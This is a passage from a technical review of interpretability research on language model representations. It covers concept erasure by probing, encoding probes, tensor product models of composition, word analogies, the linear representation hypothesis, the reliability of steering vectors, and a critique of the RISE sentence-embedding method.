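| Type of grammatical link | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

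A probe could find the starts of phrases far better than guessing, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The result for grammatical links means little, because the procedure removed almost all of the vector's 768 dimensions. Probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal across the study's six properties, though six is a small sample.

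BERT started at 94% here because it could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, accuracy started at 57.0% and fell to 33.3% after they removed part-of-speech information. Accuracy fell most on short grammatical words, and in one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, compared with a fall from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

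BERT may use phrase boundaries even though removing them at the last layer does no damage. When Elazar and colleagues removed them from earlier layers, with the words hidden, removal from the middle layers did cause damage, though only a little for the starts of phrases. They suggest that BERT may have finished using this information before the last layer.

### Removing less

A large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than no drop, because removing 264 directions can remove a lot besides parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the correct tags back to the model as extra inputs and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered, which suggests that the missing tags were enough to explain the loss. They acknowledge that the procedure may still have removed unrelated information that the model could compensate for.

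*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that a probe gives some weight to features other than the intended concept, even when conditions are as favourable as possible for learning only that concept. Removing the probe's direction therefore also removes part of those other features, and each further round of removal repeats the problem.

Newer methods work from averages instead of a series of probes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two of them. Mean projection removes, for each class, the direction from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. For 12 parts of speech that makes 12 directions, not 264. The other method comes from *LEACE* (2023), and it makes the smallest change to the vectors that leaves every class with the same average. If the correct label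 of each vector is available and there are two classes, the formula comes down to

h′ = h − (average of h's class − average of all vectors)

In the two-number example from the start, plain sentences average (0, 1) and negated ones average (0, −1), so every point moves to height 0 and keeps its x. The standard version of LEACE needs no labels once fitted, and for two classes it removes at most one direction, after rescaling the space. Once the class averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss, under standard training losses, than a probe that ignores the vector.

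Even when two classes have equal averages, a non-linear probe can still separate them if one is more spread out than the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may even rank the classes better than chance by AUROC. It also distinguishes between removing a concept overall and removing it within each category of the task the vectors are used for. Suppose men's vectors lie higher than women's among nurses and lower among surgeons. The overall averages can be equal while a probe for gender still works perfectly within each profession. Removing a concept can also damage anything correlated with it. A variant called SPLINCE is meant to limit this damage by preserving the linear relationship between the vectors and the task's labels.

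### Decodable in one place, used in another

Recent tests on larger models also find differences between what a probe can read and what affects the output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, scored 100% at all 32 layers. Changing the vectors along the direction under study had its largest effect at layer 5, which could not be identified from the identical probe scores. A narrower probe that read only this direction pointed to the first 16 layers, but not to layer 5 in particular.

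In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) decomposed a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits each vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's direction therefore mixed both kinds of feature, and its weights alone did not show which ones the model used.

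The gap between how well a direction predicts a concept and how much it influences the model's output depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a term to the broader category it belongs to. In two Llama models, these directions predicted the category fairly well and also influenced the model's choice of words. In Qwen3 14B, they often predicted the category reasonably well but had little influence on word choice. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models whether one thing causes another and then reversed the question. Linear probes could recover the direction of cause and effect in cases where the models' yes-or-no answers failed to express it.

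### When does a vector represent a property?

Machine learning researchers call any internal vector a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for something that helps to explain what a system gets right and wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria, each with a test, for saying that a model's vectors represent a property in this stricter sense.

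**Information.** The vectors carry information about the property, so one can train a successful probe.

A high probe score does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds for its task. To test this, researchers can make the property harder to extract from a vector, leave other properties alone, and check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the property, so Harding asks for a change that affects every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

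**Misrepresentation.** The vector must be capable of being wrong. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that its vector for "waltzes" represents the word as a verb. We could change the vector until probes label the word a noun, again leaving everything else unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original vector misrepresented the word.

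By these standards, Elazar and colleagues showed that the model's representations carry information about parts of speech, and gave good but incomplete evidence that the model uses it. Harding notes that iterative nullspace projection removes only information that linear probes can find, and that it does not protect other properties. For example, a model completing "The man with the children … at us" should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, that could be because the removal also damaged information about which noun is the subject. No experiment can check every other property, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

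*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same condition on information and a closely related one on use, but rejects the third criterion, the possibility of error, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. Correcting a vector is a useful test for engineers either way, since it can confirm the cause of a particular mistake.

Suppose a direction for negation passed all three tests. In the two-number example, that direction would be the second number, and removing it would do the same damage whether negation is operation A (subtract (0, 2)) or operation B (multiply by −1). Harding's correction wouldn't distinguish them either, because it has to leave other properties unchanged. It would take (3, 1) to (3, −1), as A does, even in a model where negation gives (−3, −1), as B does. The tests also start with a finished vector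 and follow its effects through later layers, so they don't identify the attention heads and MLPs that wrote the direction.

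## Can a representation be rebuilt from its linguistic parts?

A probe predicts one property of a text from its vector. Some researchers instead predict the whole vector from a description of the text, such as its words and their grammatical roles. Anything in the vector that the description doesn't capture shows up as prediction error. This approach is also closer to modelling an operation, because a formula that builds the vector for "cats chase dogs" from the sentence's parts also predicts how the vector should change when one part changes.

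### Running a probe backwards

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) introduce an encoding probe, named after a similar method in neuroscience, to compare how much different properties shape a model's vectors. Ordinary probe scores don't allow this comparison because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels. On the speech model wav2vec2, for example, ordinary probes at their best layers identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores don't show which property has more influence.

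The encoding probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. It predicts all 768 numbers of a vector from several sets of features at once. Shen and colleagues measure the share of the variance that it fails to explain, then drop one set of features, refit the probe and see how much that share rises:

contribution of a property = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all features

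If the full probe leaves 60% unexplained and the probe without syntax leaves 65%, syntax contributes 5 percentage points. This figure excludes anything the syntactic features share with the word features, since the probe without syntax still includes the word features.

A property can be easy to decode yet account for almost none of a representation's variance. Suppose the first number in a vector is 10 or −10 depending on the speaker, and the second is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on tense. A probe can decode tense perfectly, but tense accounts for only about 0.01% of the vector's variance.

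Shen and colleagues found real cases of this kind. In a version of wav2vec2 tuned to identify speakers, removing speaker identity from the features left almost all the variance in the top layers unexplained. Removing phonetic features made hardly any difference there, although an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds more accurately than always guessing the most common one. In the original wav2vec2, acoustic features such as pitch contributed more than speaker identity at every layer, including the last, where the speaker was easiest to decode.

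In BERT, word features contributed more than syntactic features at every layer, but removing the syntactic features raised the error even when the word features stayed in. Shen and colleagues conclude that the correlation between syntax and words doesn't fully explain why syntax can be decoded. Their choice of word features weakens this evidence. They describe each word by its fastText vector, and a linear probe gets the part of speech right from those vectors only 62.8% of the time. The syntactic features may therefore be adding information about the word itself that is hard to extract from its fastText vector.

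The size of a feature set also affects its measured contribution. When they compressed the word features in wav2vec2 from 100 dimensions to 25, the same number as for acoustics, the contribution of words fell to 57% of its former size. They therefore trust comparisons of one property across models more than rankings of properties within a model. The method also doesn't use the model's output, so a property that explains little variance could still matter a great deal to later layers.

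### Adjectives as matrices

The encoding probe adds up the effects of separate features. Combining word vectors into a phrase vector, the subject of an older line of research, is harder because words affect each other's meanings. For example, "red" describes the outside of a red Ferrari but the inside of a red watermelon, and a fake gun isn't a gun. For this reason, formal semanticists often treat an adjective as a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns the meaning of the phrase.

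Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, turned that function into a matrix:

p = Bv

Here v is the vector of the noun, B is the matrix of the adjective and p is the vector of the phrase. The vectors came from counting which words appeared in the same sentences across 2.83 billion tokens of text and compressing the counts to 300 numbers, not from a neural network. Counting phrases like "red car" as if each were a single word produced the phrase vectors that B had to predict.

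Baroni and Zamparelli fitted a separate matrix for each of 36 adjectives, leaving out the phrase to be predicted each time. Across 26,440 phrases, this method came closer to the real phrase vectors than adding the two word vectors, multiplying them element by element, or using one matrix for all adjectives. It did best with frequent, ambiguous adjectives. They hoped that a single matrix for "green" could move "chair" towards colours and "initiative" towards politics, but did not test this directly.

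Each B is an operator fitted on pairs of "before" and "after" vectors. Later researchers have fitted matrices to factual relations in much the same way. Each B is specific to one adjective, so the approach doesn't work for adjectives without a fitted matrix.

### Predicting a phrase from its parts

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, looked for one rule that would cover all kinds of phrases in four transformers, including BERT and GPT-2. They took 823,000 phrases, split each in two according to its parse tree, and ran the whole phrase and both halves through the model separately. In most cases the best predictor was a weighted sum of the halves plus a fixed vector β. For BERT it was

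"green eggs and ham" ≈ 12 × "green eggs" + 20 × "and ham" + β

A small neural network usually did no better. The raw similarities were misleadingly high because these models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so Liu and Neubig also measured how far each prediction was from the vector of a random phrase.

The rule can predict a phrase's vector even when the phrase's meaning doesn't come from its parts, as with idioms. Liu and Neubig had people rate how far the meanings of about 1,000 phrases, including some idioms, came from their parts. They compared these ratings with how well the rule fit two kinds of vector from each model. The highest of the eight correlations was 0.19, and several were close to zero. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas".

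Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested this on newer embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search. They predicted the vectors of 8,956 compounds like "bookstore" from the vectors of their two words. The first two columns of numbers give the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors. The last column gives how clearly the similarities for addition differ from those between random compounds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1.

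| Embedding model | Addition | Ridge regression | Separation from random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

Plain addition does surprisingly well in the three newer models. BERT has the highest similarities, but they mean little because random compounds in BERT are also very similar to each other.

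Invented compounds such as "zoodough" gave almost the same results as real ones. Nagar and colleagues take this to suggest that composition comes from the architecture rather than the training data. The compounds were new, but the networks had still been trained on vast amounts of text, so separating the two explanations would require testing untrained networks.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models represent about adjective-noun phrases with how they answer questions about them. One task is to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence without its adjective. For example, "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested. Linear probes did better than chance in every model family, and instruction tuning changed their results little. The models' own answers varied far more. On this task,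 the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 before instruction tuning and 18 after it. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the models use this information when they answer.

### Who chases whom

Addition has an obvious limitation, which is that it ignores order. The vector for "book" plus the vector for "store" is the same as "store" plus "book". In a sentence, this can lose the meaning altogether:

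cats + chase + dogs = dogs + chase + cats

A network has to record each word's position as well as which words are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

Unequal weights, like BERT's 12 and 20, make the two orders differ, but they don't make the positions easy to read. If the subject has weight 12 and the object 20, the part of the vector along the "cats" direction is 12 when cats are the subject, 20 when they are the object and 0 when they are absent, so no single threshold separates the subject case from the other two. The network could instead use one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". That works, but it then needs a separate vector for every combination of word and position, and none of these vectors can be worked out from the others.

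McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether networks use a third solution, the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the team, proposed in the 1980s. Each word is a filler with a vector f, and each position is a role with a vector r. The representation of the whole is

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a matrix. We add up these matrices, flatten the sum into a vector, and apply an affine map with W and b.

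Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), while the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). We can leave out "chase", which has the same role in both sentences. Then:

- cats ⊗ subject has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).
- dogs ⊗ object has the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1).
- Their sum has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), or (4, −2, 3, 1) as one vector.

If W doubles every number and b adds 1 to each, the final representation is (9, −3, 7, 3). For "dogs chase cats", the sum is (4, 2, 3, −1) and the final representation is (9, 5, 7, −1). A plain sum of the two nouns would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

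To recover the subject, we undo W and b and take the dot product of each row with (½, ½). For "cats chase dogs" this gives 4×½ − 2×½ = 1 and 3×½ + 1×½ = 2, so we get (1, 2), which is the vector for "cats". This works because (½, ½) has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Using (½, −½) instead recovers "dogs". This step, called unbinding, is linear, so a linear probe can do it.

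The formula also predicts how different edits should change the vector. Replacing "cats" with "dogs" as the subject changes the matrix by (2, −1) ⊗ (1, 1), whatever the object is, so this edit always adds the same step. Exchanging subject and object, in this example, reverses the sign of the second number in each row, for any two nouns. Multiplying by a single matrix can do this for every pair, but adding a fixed step can't. If the data contained every pair of nouns in both orders, the mean difference vector would be zero.

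### From a formula to a probe

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used unbinding to build probes without training them. They fitted the formula to the vectors that six models produce for sentences like "the actor will see the chef", then calculated the weights of linear probes for the subject, verb and object from the fitted W, b, fillers and roles. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones. They all used the same word vectors and differed only in which role they unbound. Training subject and object probes separately does not reveal this connection.

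The same study shows why explained variance can mislead. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then fitted the formula to the vectors in which the networks stored the sequences. The formula explained about 94% of the variance on average. When they replaced the networks' vectors with the formula's, the networks still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time, so the unexplained 6% hardly mattered for the task.

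### Putting the formula into the network

This kind of substitution is the central test in DISCOVER, the method McCoy and colleagues use. They first choose the fillers and roles, then train f, r, W and b so that the formula's vectors come as close as possible to the network's own. Finally, they put the formula's vectors into the network and count how often its output is still entirely correct.

In small networks that reverse lists of letters, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of roles. When each role gave a letter's position counted from both ends, accuracy was at least 99.98% in all ten networks. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, worked badly. Describing each letter by its neighbours also did worse than using positions, even though it used 729 roles instead of 21. So having many adjustable numbers isn't enough to make the formula fit.

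McCoy and colleagues then moved to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and gave it six tasks from four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** working out sums like 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing a conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Code:** predicting the output of a short Python program.
- **Language:** making a sentence passive, changing it from past to present tense, or turning it into a question.

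The roles were more complicated here because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. McCoy and colleagues therefore assumed that each token's vector holds that token and all the ones before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", each with a role that depends on its own position and the position of "helped". They fitted one formula per layer and replaced the vectors at every layer for the whole input, except for the fixed wording. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the replacements.

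Its accuracy barely changed. Of the six tasks, arithmetic had the largest average loss, at 2.36 percentage points. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine several tokens.

In this test, the network has to generate the answer itself. The formula has a term for each number in 7 + −6 × 3, but none for the product −18. GPT-OSS presumably computes the product while it answers, or can do so when the earlier vectors don't supply it. The researchers supplied the roles by writing rules for each task that assign one to every token.

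Replacing a model's vectors with ones computed from a formula can even improve results. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reproduce a sentence from the vector at its final period. For complex sentences and GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network reproduced the sentence correctly 71% of the time from the real vectors and 96% of the time from the formula's vectors. They argue that the real vectors follow the formula imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula starts from the correct words in the correct order, so it can also restore information that the model's vector had lost. A successful substitution therefore shows that the formula keeps what the task needs, but not that the model's own vector holds everything in the formula.

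### Moving "clever" to another noun

Edits to part of a vector are a more demanding test of the formula, because the rest of the vector stays as the network made it. Suppose the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues subtract the term for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the term for "clever" as the object's adjective:

h′ = h − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

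GPT-OSS then behaves as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula gives the size and direction of this step, which depend on the word being moved, so "polite" needs a different step from "clever".

They tried 31 types of edit, which had the intended effect 90.3% of the time on average. Here are the results for five of them:

| Edit | Intended output (%) |
|---|---|
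| Replace a number in a sum | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |

Replacing a word worked almost as well when only the vector at that word was edited, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well that way. Information about which word is present seems to be mostly in the vector at that word, while information about structure seems to be spread over the tokens that follow.

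The kind of structure is less clear. For the vectors at final periods, roles based on word order fitted complex sentences better than roles based on syntax. In GPT-OSS's language tasks, though, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. The vectors at individual words may contain syntax that the vector at the period doesn't keep, or the model may represent syntax more clearly when a task requires it.

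### How does the network build this structure?

DISCOVER describes the vectors a model produces but doesn't identify how the model computes them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that GPT-OSS multiplies fillers by roles, and transformers usually have no component that computes a tensor product, so attention heads and MLPs must produce vectors with this structure in some other way. Several other proposals for binding words to positions are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses.

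A further test rules out the idea that every combination of word and role has its own unrelated vector. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula could do no better on n new combinations than assign the words to the empty places at random, which is right once in n! attempts, or one in six for three. The formula did much better than this for almost all the networks. In GPT-OSS, arithmetic was the exception.

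However, these combinations were new only to the formula. The network could have learned them in training, so the test doesn't show that it could build the right vector for a new combination. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word appeared as an object. They suggest that training may arrange the vectors of familiar combinations neatly without giving the network a general procedure for making new ones.

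## Is a change of meaning a step in a fixed direction?

In McCoy and colleagues' fitted formula, replacing one subject with another always adds the same vector, regardless of the object. This is the simplest kind of operator, h′ = h + v, where v is the same for every input. Researchers usually estimate v with the mean difference vector. The idea is older than transformers and became famous through puzzles about single words.

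### King − man + woman

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that "queen" differs from "king" in roughly the same direction as "woman" differs from "man". Their models gave each word one vector, regardless of context. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", one computes king − man + woman and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result.

In practice, researchers exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lifted this restriction on a standard set of 19,544 questions. The nearest word was then the one the question started from ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases, and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%.

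With the restriction back in place, accuracy averaged 60% across the 14 categories of question in one set of word vectors. Linzen compared this with ignoring "man" and "woman" and returning the nearest neighbour of "king", which was right about 24% of the time. So the difference between the words helps, but how much depends on the category. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction gave 45%, because a noun's plural is close to its singular. Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy in most categories, from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, although the same difference is involved both ways.

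*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the problem to differences that aren't similar enough to each other. A short calculation shows how similar they need to be. Let all word vectors have length 1, let b be "king" and b\* "queen", and let s be woman − man and t be queen − king. The result b + s is closer to b\* than to b only if

s·t > ½‖t‖²

If s and t are equally long, their cosine similarity must exceed ½, which means the angle between them must be less than 60°. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so steps 70° apart have a good deal in common. But adding one of those steps to "king" still gives a point whose nearest word is "king". Linzen's 93% is therefore compatible with a shared direction for each relation, though it suggests that this direction is usually too small a part of each difference to get from one word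 to the other.

### From reading a concept to changing it

A step can also change what a language model is about to write. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people use "linear representation" for three different claims. One is that pairs like king–queen and man–woman differ in the same direction. Another is that a linear probe can read the concept, and another is that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. Park and colleagues connect the three at the very end of a language model, where the vector λ for the text so far meets an output vector γ for each word in the vocabulary:

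P(next word is y) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

The log odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the difference between the two output vectors gives the weights of a linear probe on λ. If every male–female pair differs in the same direction g, then g is a probe for gender across the whole vocabulary.

Adding a step s to λ changes those log odds by s·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). To change gender alone, s must have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. The probe direction g may not meet these conditions if used as the step. Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises both scores by 1, so the text becomes more female and more French. Adding (1, −1) raises the score for gender by 1 and leaves the score for French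 unchanged. In this example, the direction that changes gender alone is 45° away from the probe direction for gender.

These angles depend on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Training doesn't make the choice for us. If we multiply the first number of λ by 10 and divide the first number of every γ by 10, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but the angles between concepts change. Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts independently varying concepts at right angles. Under this choice, the probe direction and the step coincide. In the original coordinates, the step is

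s = C⁻¹g

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using C relies on an assumption about the vocabulary, which is that knowing a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. In one test, the model had to continue "Long live the". As the researchers added more of the male-to-female step, "queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word. Across a set of similar prompts, the step hardly changed the model's preference between "king" and "King".

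The mathematics covers only the last step of the model, where the log odds depend linearly on λ by design. In earlier layers, nonlinear functions lie between the representation and the output. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. One reason is that the spaces are high-dimensional, and rescaling by the covariance can also produce right angles. They are therefore weak evidence that the model separates concepts, but the "Long live the" test doesn't depend on them.

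Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a step respond differently when the coordinates change. Converting one into the other requires an inner product. Researchers often skip the conversion and add a probe's weights directly to a representation, since both are lists of the same length. A mean difference vector doesn't need converting because it is already a difference between representations.

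### The same push on different inputs

Steering means adding a vector to a model's representations while it runs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examines how steering works on individual inputs, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported averages. It uses 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. In each question, only one answer displays a trait.

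They ran the model on each question with each answer and took the residual-stream vectors at the answer's token. They used the mean difference between the two sets as the steering vector. They then added it to the last token's vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer with the trait. The slope of this preference against the strength is the input's steerability. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the model prefer that answer less.

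Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had inputs for which it was negative. In several datasets, almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. The format of the questions was part of the reason. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, but some vectors still worked much better when it was A, and others when it was B. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

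*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a steering vector. All seven had the intended effect on average, but all often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. The vectors often pointed in different directions and none clearly worked best, so it is hard to call any one of them the model's direction for a trait.

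Some traits are more steerable than others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that across 36 datasets on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, steering was more reliable when the individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions to their mean. The mean alone doesn't show how closely they align, but this is easy to check before using a mean difference vector.

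Similar differences don't guarantee similar steering results on individual prompts, though. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 100 concepts in two small chat models. For each test prompt, they computed the difference between the model's vectors with and without a request for the concept, and recorded how strongly they had to steer before the concept appeared in the output. In one of the models, prompts with similar differences were no more alike than other prompts in the steering strength they needed (correlation −0.034).

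Gao and colleagues explain this by splitting the steering vector into a part along the prompt's own difference vector and a part perpendicular to it. When they shrank the perpendicular part, the output stayed coherent for longer, but it took more steering for the concept to appear. They argue that whether this part helps or hinders depends on the mix of other concepts in the input, which can't be determined from the difference vector. The lack of correlation is consistent with their account, but it would also be consistent with any other influence on steering that they didn't measure.

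They also conclude that the unevenness comes from the geometry of the representations and not just from badly estimated vectors. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) suggests that the vectors are partly the cause. It looks for "sharp" directions, in which a tiny change to the steering vector causes large and erratic changes in behaviour. Steering along these directions alone pushed 53–100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition. Removing them from an ordinary mean difference vector typically shortened it by less than 3% and turned it by less than 14°, but the trimmed vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons on open-ended text. So two vectors can be almost identical by cosine similarity and still affect the model differently.

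Other recent work abandons the fixed step. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that the same steering strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, and tries to predict whether steering will succeed. *MetaSteer* (2026) learns a nonlinear change that depends on the context.

Steering tests whether adding a vector v has the desired effect on the output, but not whether the representation of the changed sentence lies at h + v. Adding v may produce the desired output even if no natural sentence has a representation near h + v. It may also work badly when h + v is close to the changed sentence's representation. To test whether the change is a fixed step, we have to compare h + v with the vector the model computes for the changed sentence.

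### How RISE moves a sentence

Freenor and Alvarez make this comparison for whole sentences, using embedding models. These models' sentence vectors have a constant length, which we can take to be 1, so they all lie on a sphere. A straight step would usually leave the sphere. Their method, Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), therefore moves each vector along the surface. It learns from pairs of a plain sentence n and a changed sentence v:

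1. Find the direction in which to leave n to reach v by the shortest route along the sphere. The result, log(v) at n, is a vector at right angles to n whose length is the angle between n and v.
2. Apply a rotation R(n) that carries n to a fixed reference direction, e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), and rotate the vector from step 1 with it.
3. Average the rotated vectors over all pairs to get a single prototype p.
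4. For a new sentence n\*, rotate p back with the inverse of R(n\*) to get ξ, and move from n\* in that direction.

The last move uses the formula

v\* = cos(‖ξ‖) n\* + sin(‖ξ‖) ξ/‖ξ‖

Suppose a plain sentence is (0, 1, 0) and its negation is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The angle between them is 0.64 radians, or 37°, so step 1 gives (0, 0, 0.64). Rotating (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) affects only the first two numbers, so the vector remains (0, 0, 0.64). If this is our only pair, that vector is also the prototype. For a new sentence (0.6, 0.8, 0), rotating the prototype back also leaves it unchanged, and the prediction is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6).

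The rotation made no difference in this example, and it probably makes little difference in practice. The rotations (or reflections) that Freenor and Alvarez describe act only in the plane containing n and e₁. The vector from step 1 can point in d − 1 independent directions, and the rotation affects only one of them. In OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the three models they used, that is one direction out of 3,071. Unless meaning changes lie mostly along that direction, RISE does nearly the same thing as averaging the changes without rotating them.

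Freenor and Alvarez tested three changes: negating a sentence, making it conditional and making it more polite. They started with 1,000 plain sentences in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu) and had GPT-4.5 write the changed versions. The embedding models they tested included bge-m3 and a multilingual BERT. They learned a prototype in one language, applied it to held-out sentences in all seven, and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors. The average similarity was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness.

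### How much of the score does RISE earn?

Freenor and Alvarez compared RISE with two other methods. One is a mean difference vector adapted to the sphere. The other, Procrustes alignment, finds the single rotation of the whole space that brings the plain sentences as close as possible to their changed versions. They also used two existing English datasets. BLiMP has sentence pairs that differ in a small point of grammar, and SICK has pairs related in meaning.

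| Method (cosine similarity) | BLiMP | SICK | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference vector | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

RISE and the mean difference vector perform almost equally well, as expected if the rotation changes so little. The results therefore don't show that treating changes of meaning as rotations captures anything that a plain average misses.

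Procrustes may well fail across languages because its rotation fitted the training language too closely. Freenor and Alvarez instead say that a single rotation is too rigid. But a rotation in 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million adjustable numbers, while a RISE prototype has about 3,000, and there were at most 1,000 pairs per language to learn from. Overfitting would also explain why Procrustes does best on BLiMP, where the training and test sentences are alike.

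The SICK scores for RISE are inconsistent. One table gives 0.623, 0.631 and 0.736 for the three models, an average of 0.663, but the comparison with other methods gives 0.84, higher than any single model's score. The appendix with the full comparison doesn't explain the difference. The comparison's BLiMP score is also higher than the best single model's score of 0.961, but by a smaller margin.

A more serious problem is that Freenor and Alvarez don't report how similar the plain sentences already were to their changed versions. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may be close before RISE does anything. To see how much this could matter, let θ be the angle between a sentence and its changed version, and let c be the cosine similarity between each individual change and the average change. If all the changes are equally large, the average has length φ = cθ,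 and the expected score is

cos θ cos φ + c sin θ sin φ

Suppose untouched pairs have a similarity of 0.75 and c is only 0.37. The score is then 0.723 + 0.065 = 0.788, which is RISE's average for negation. Leaving every sentence unchanged would have scored 0.75. The predicted vector would also have a similarity of 0.96 with the original sentence, so it would still be much closer to the original than to its target, like "king" in Linzen's test. These starting values are invented, but they are consistent with the reported averages.

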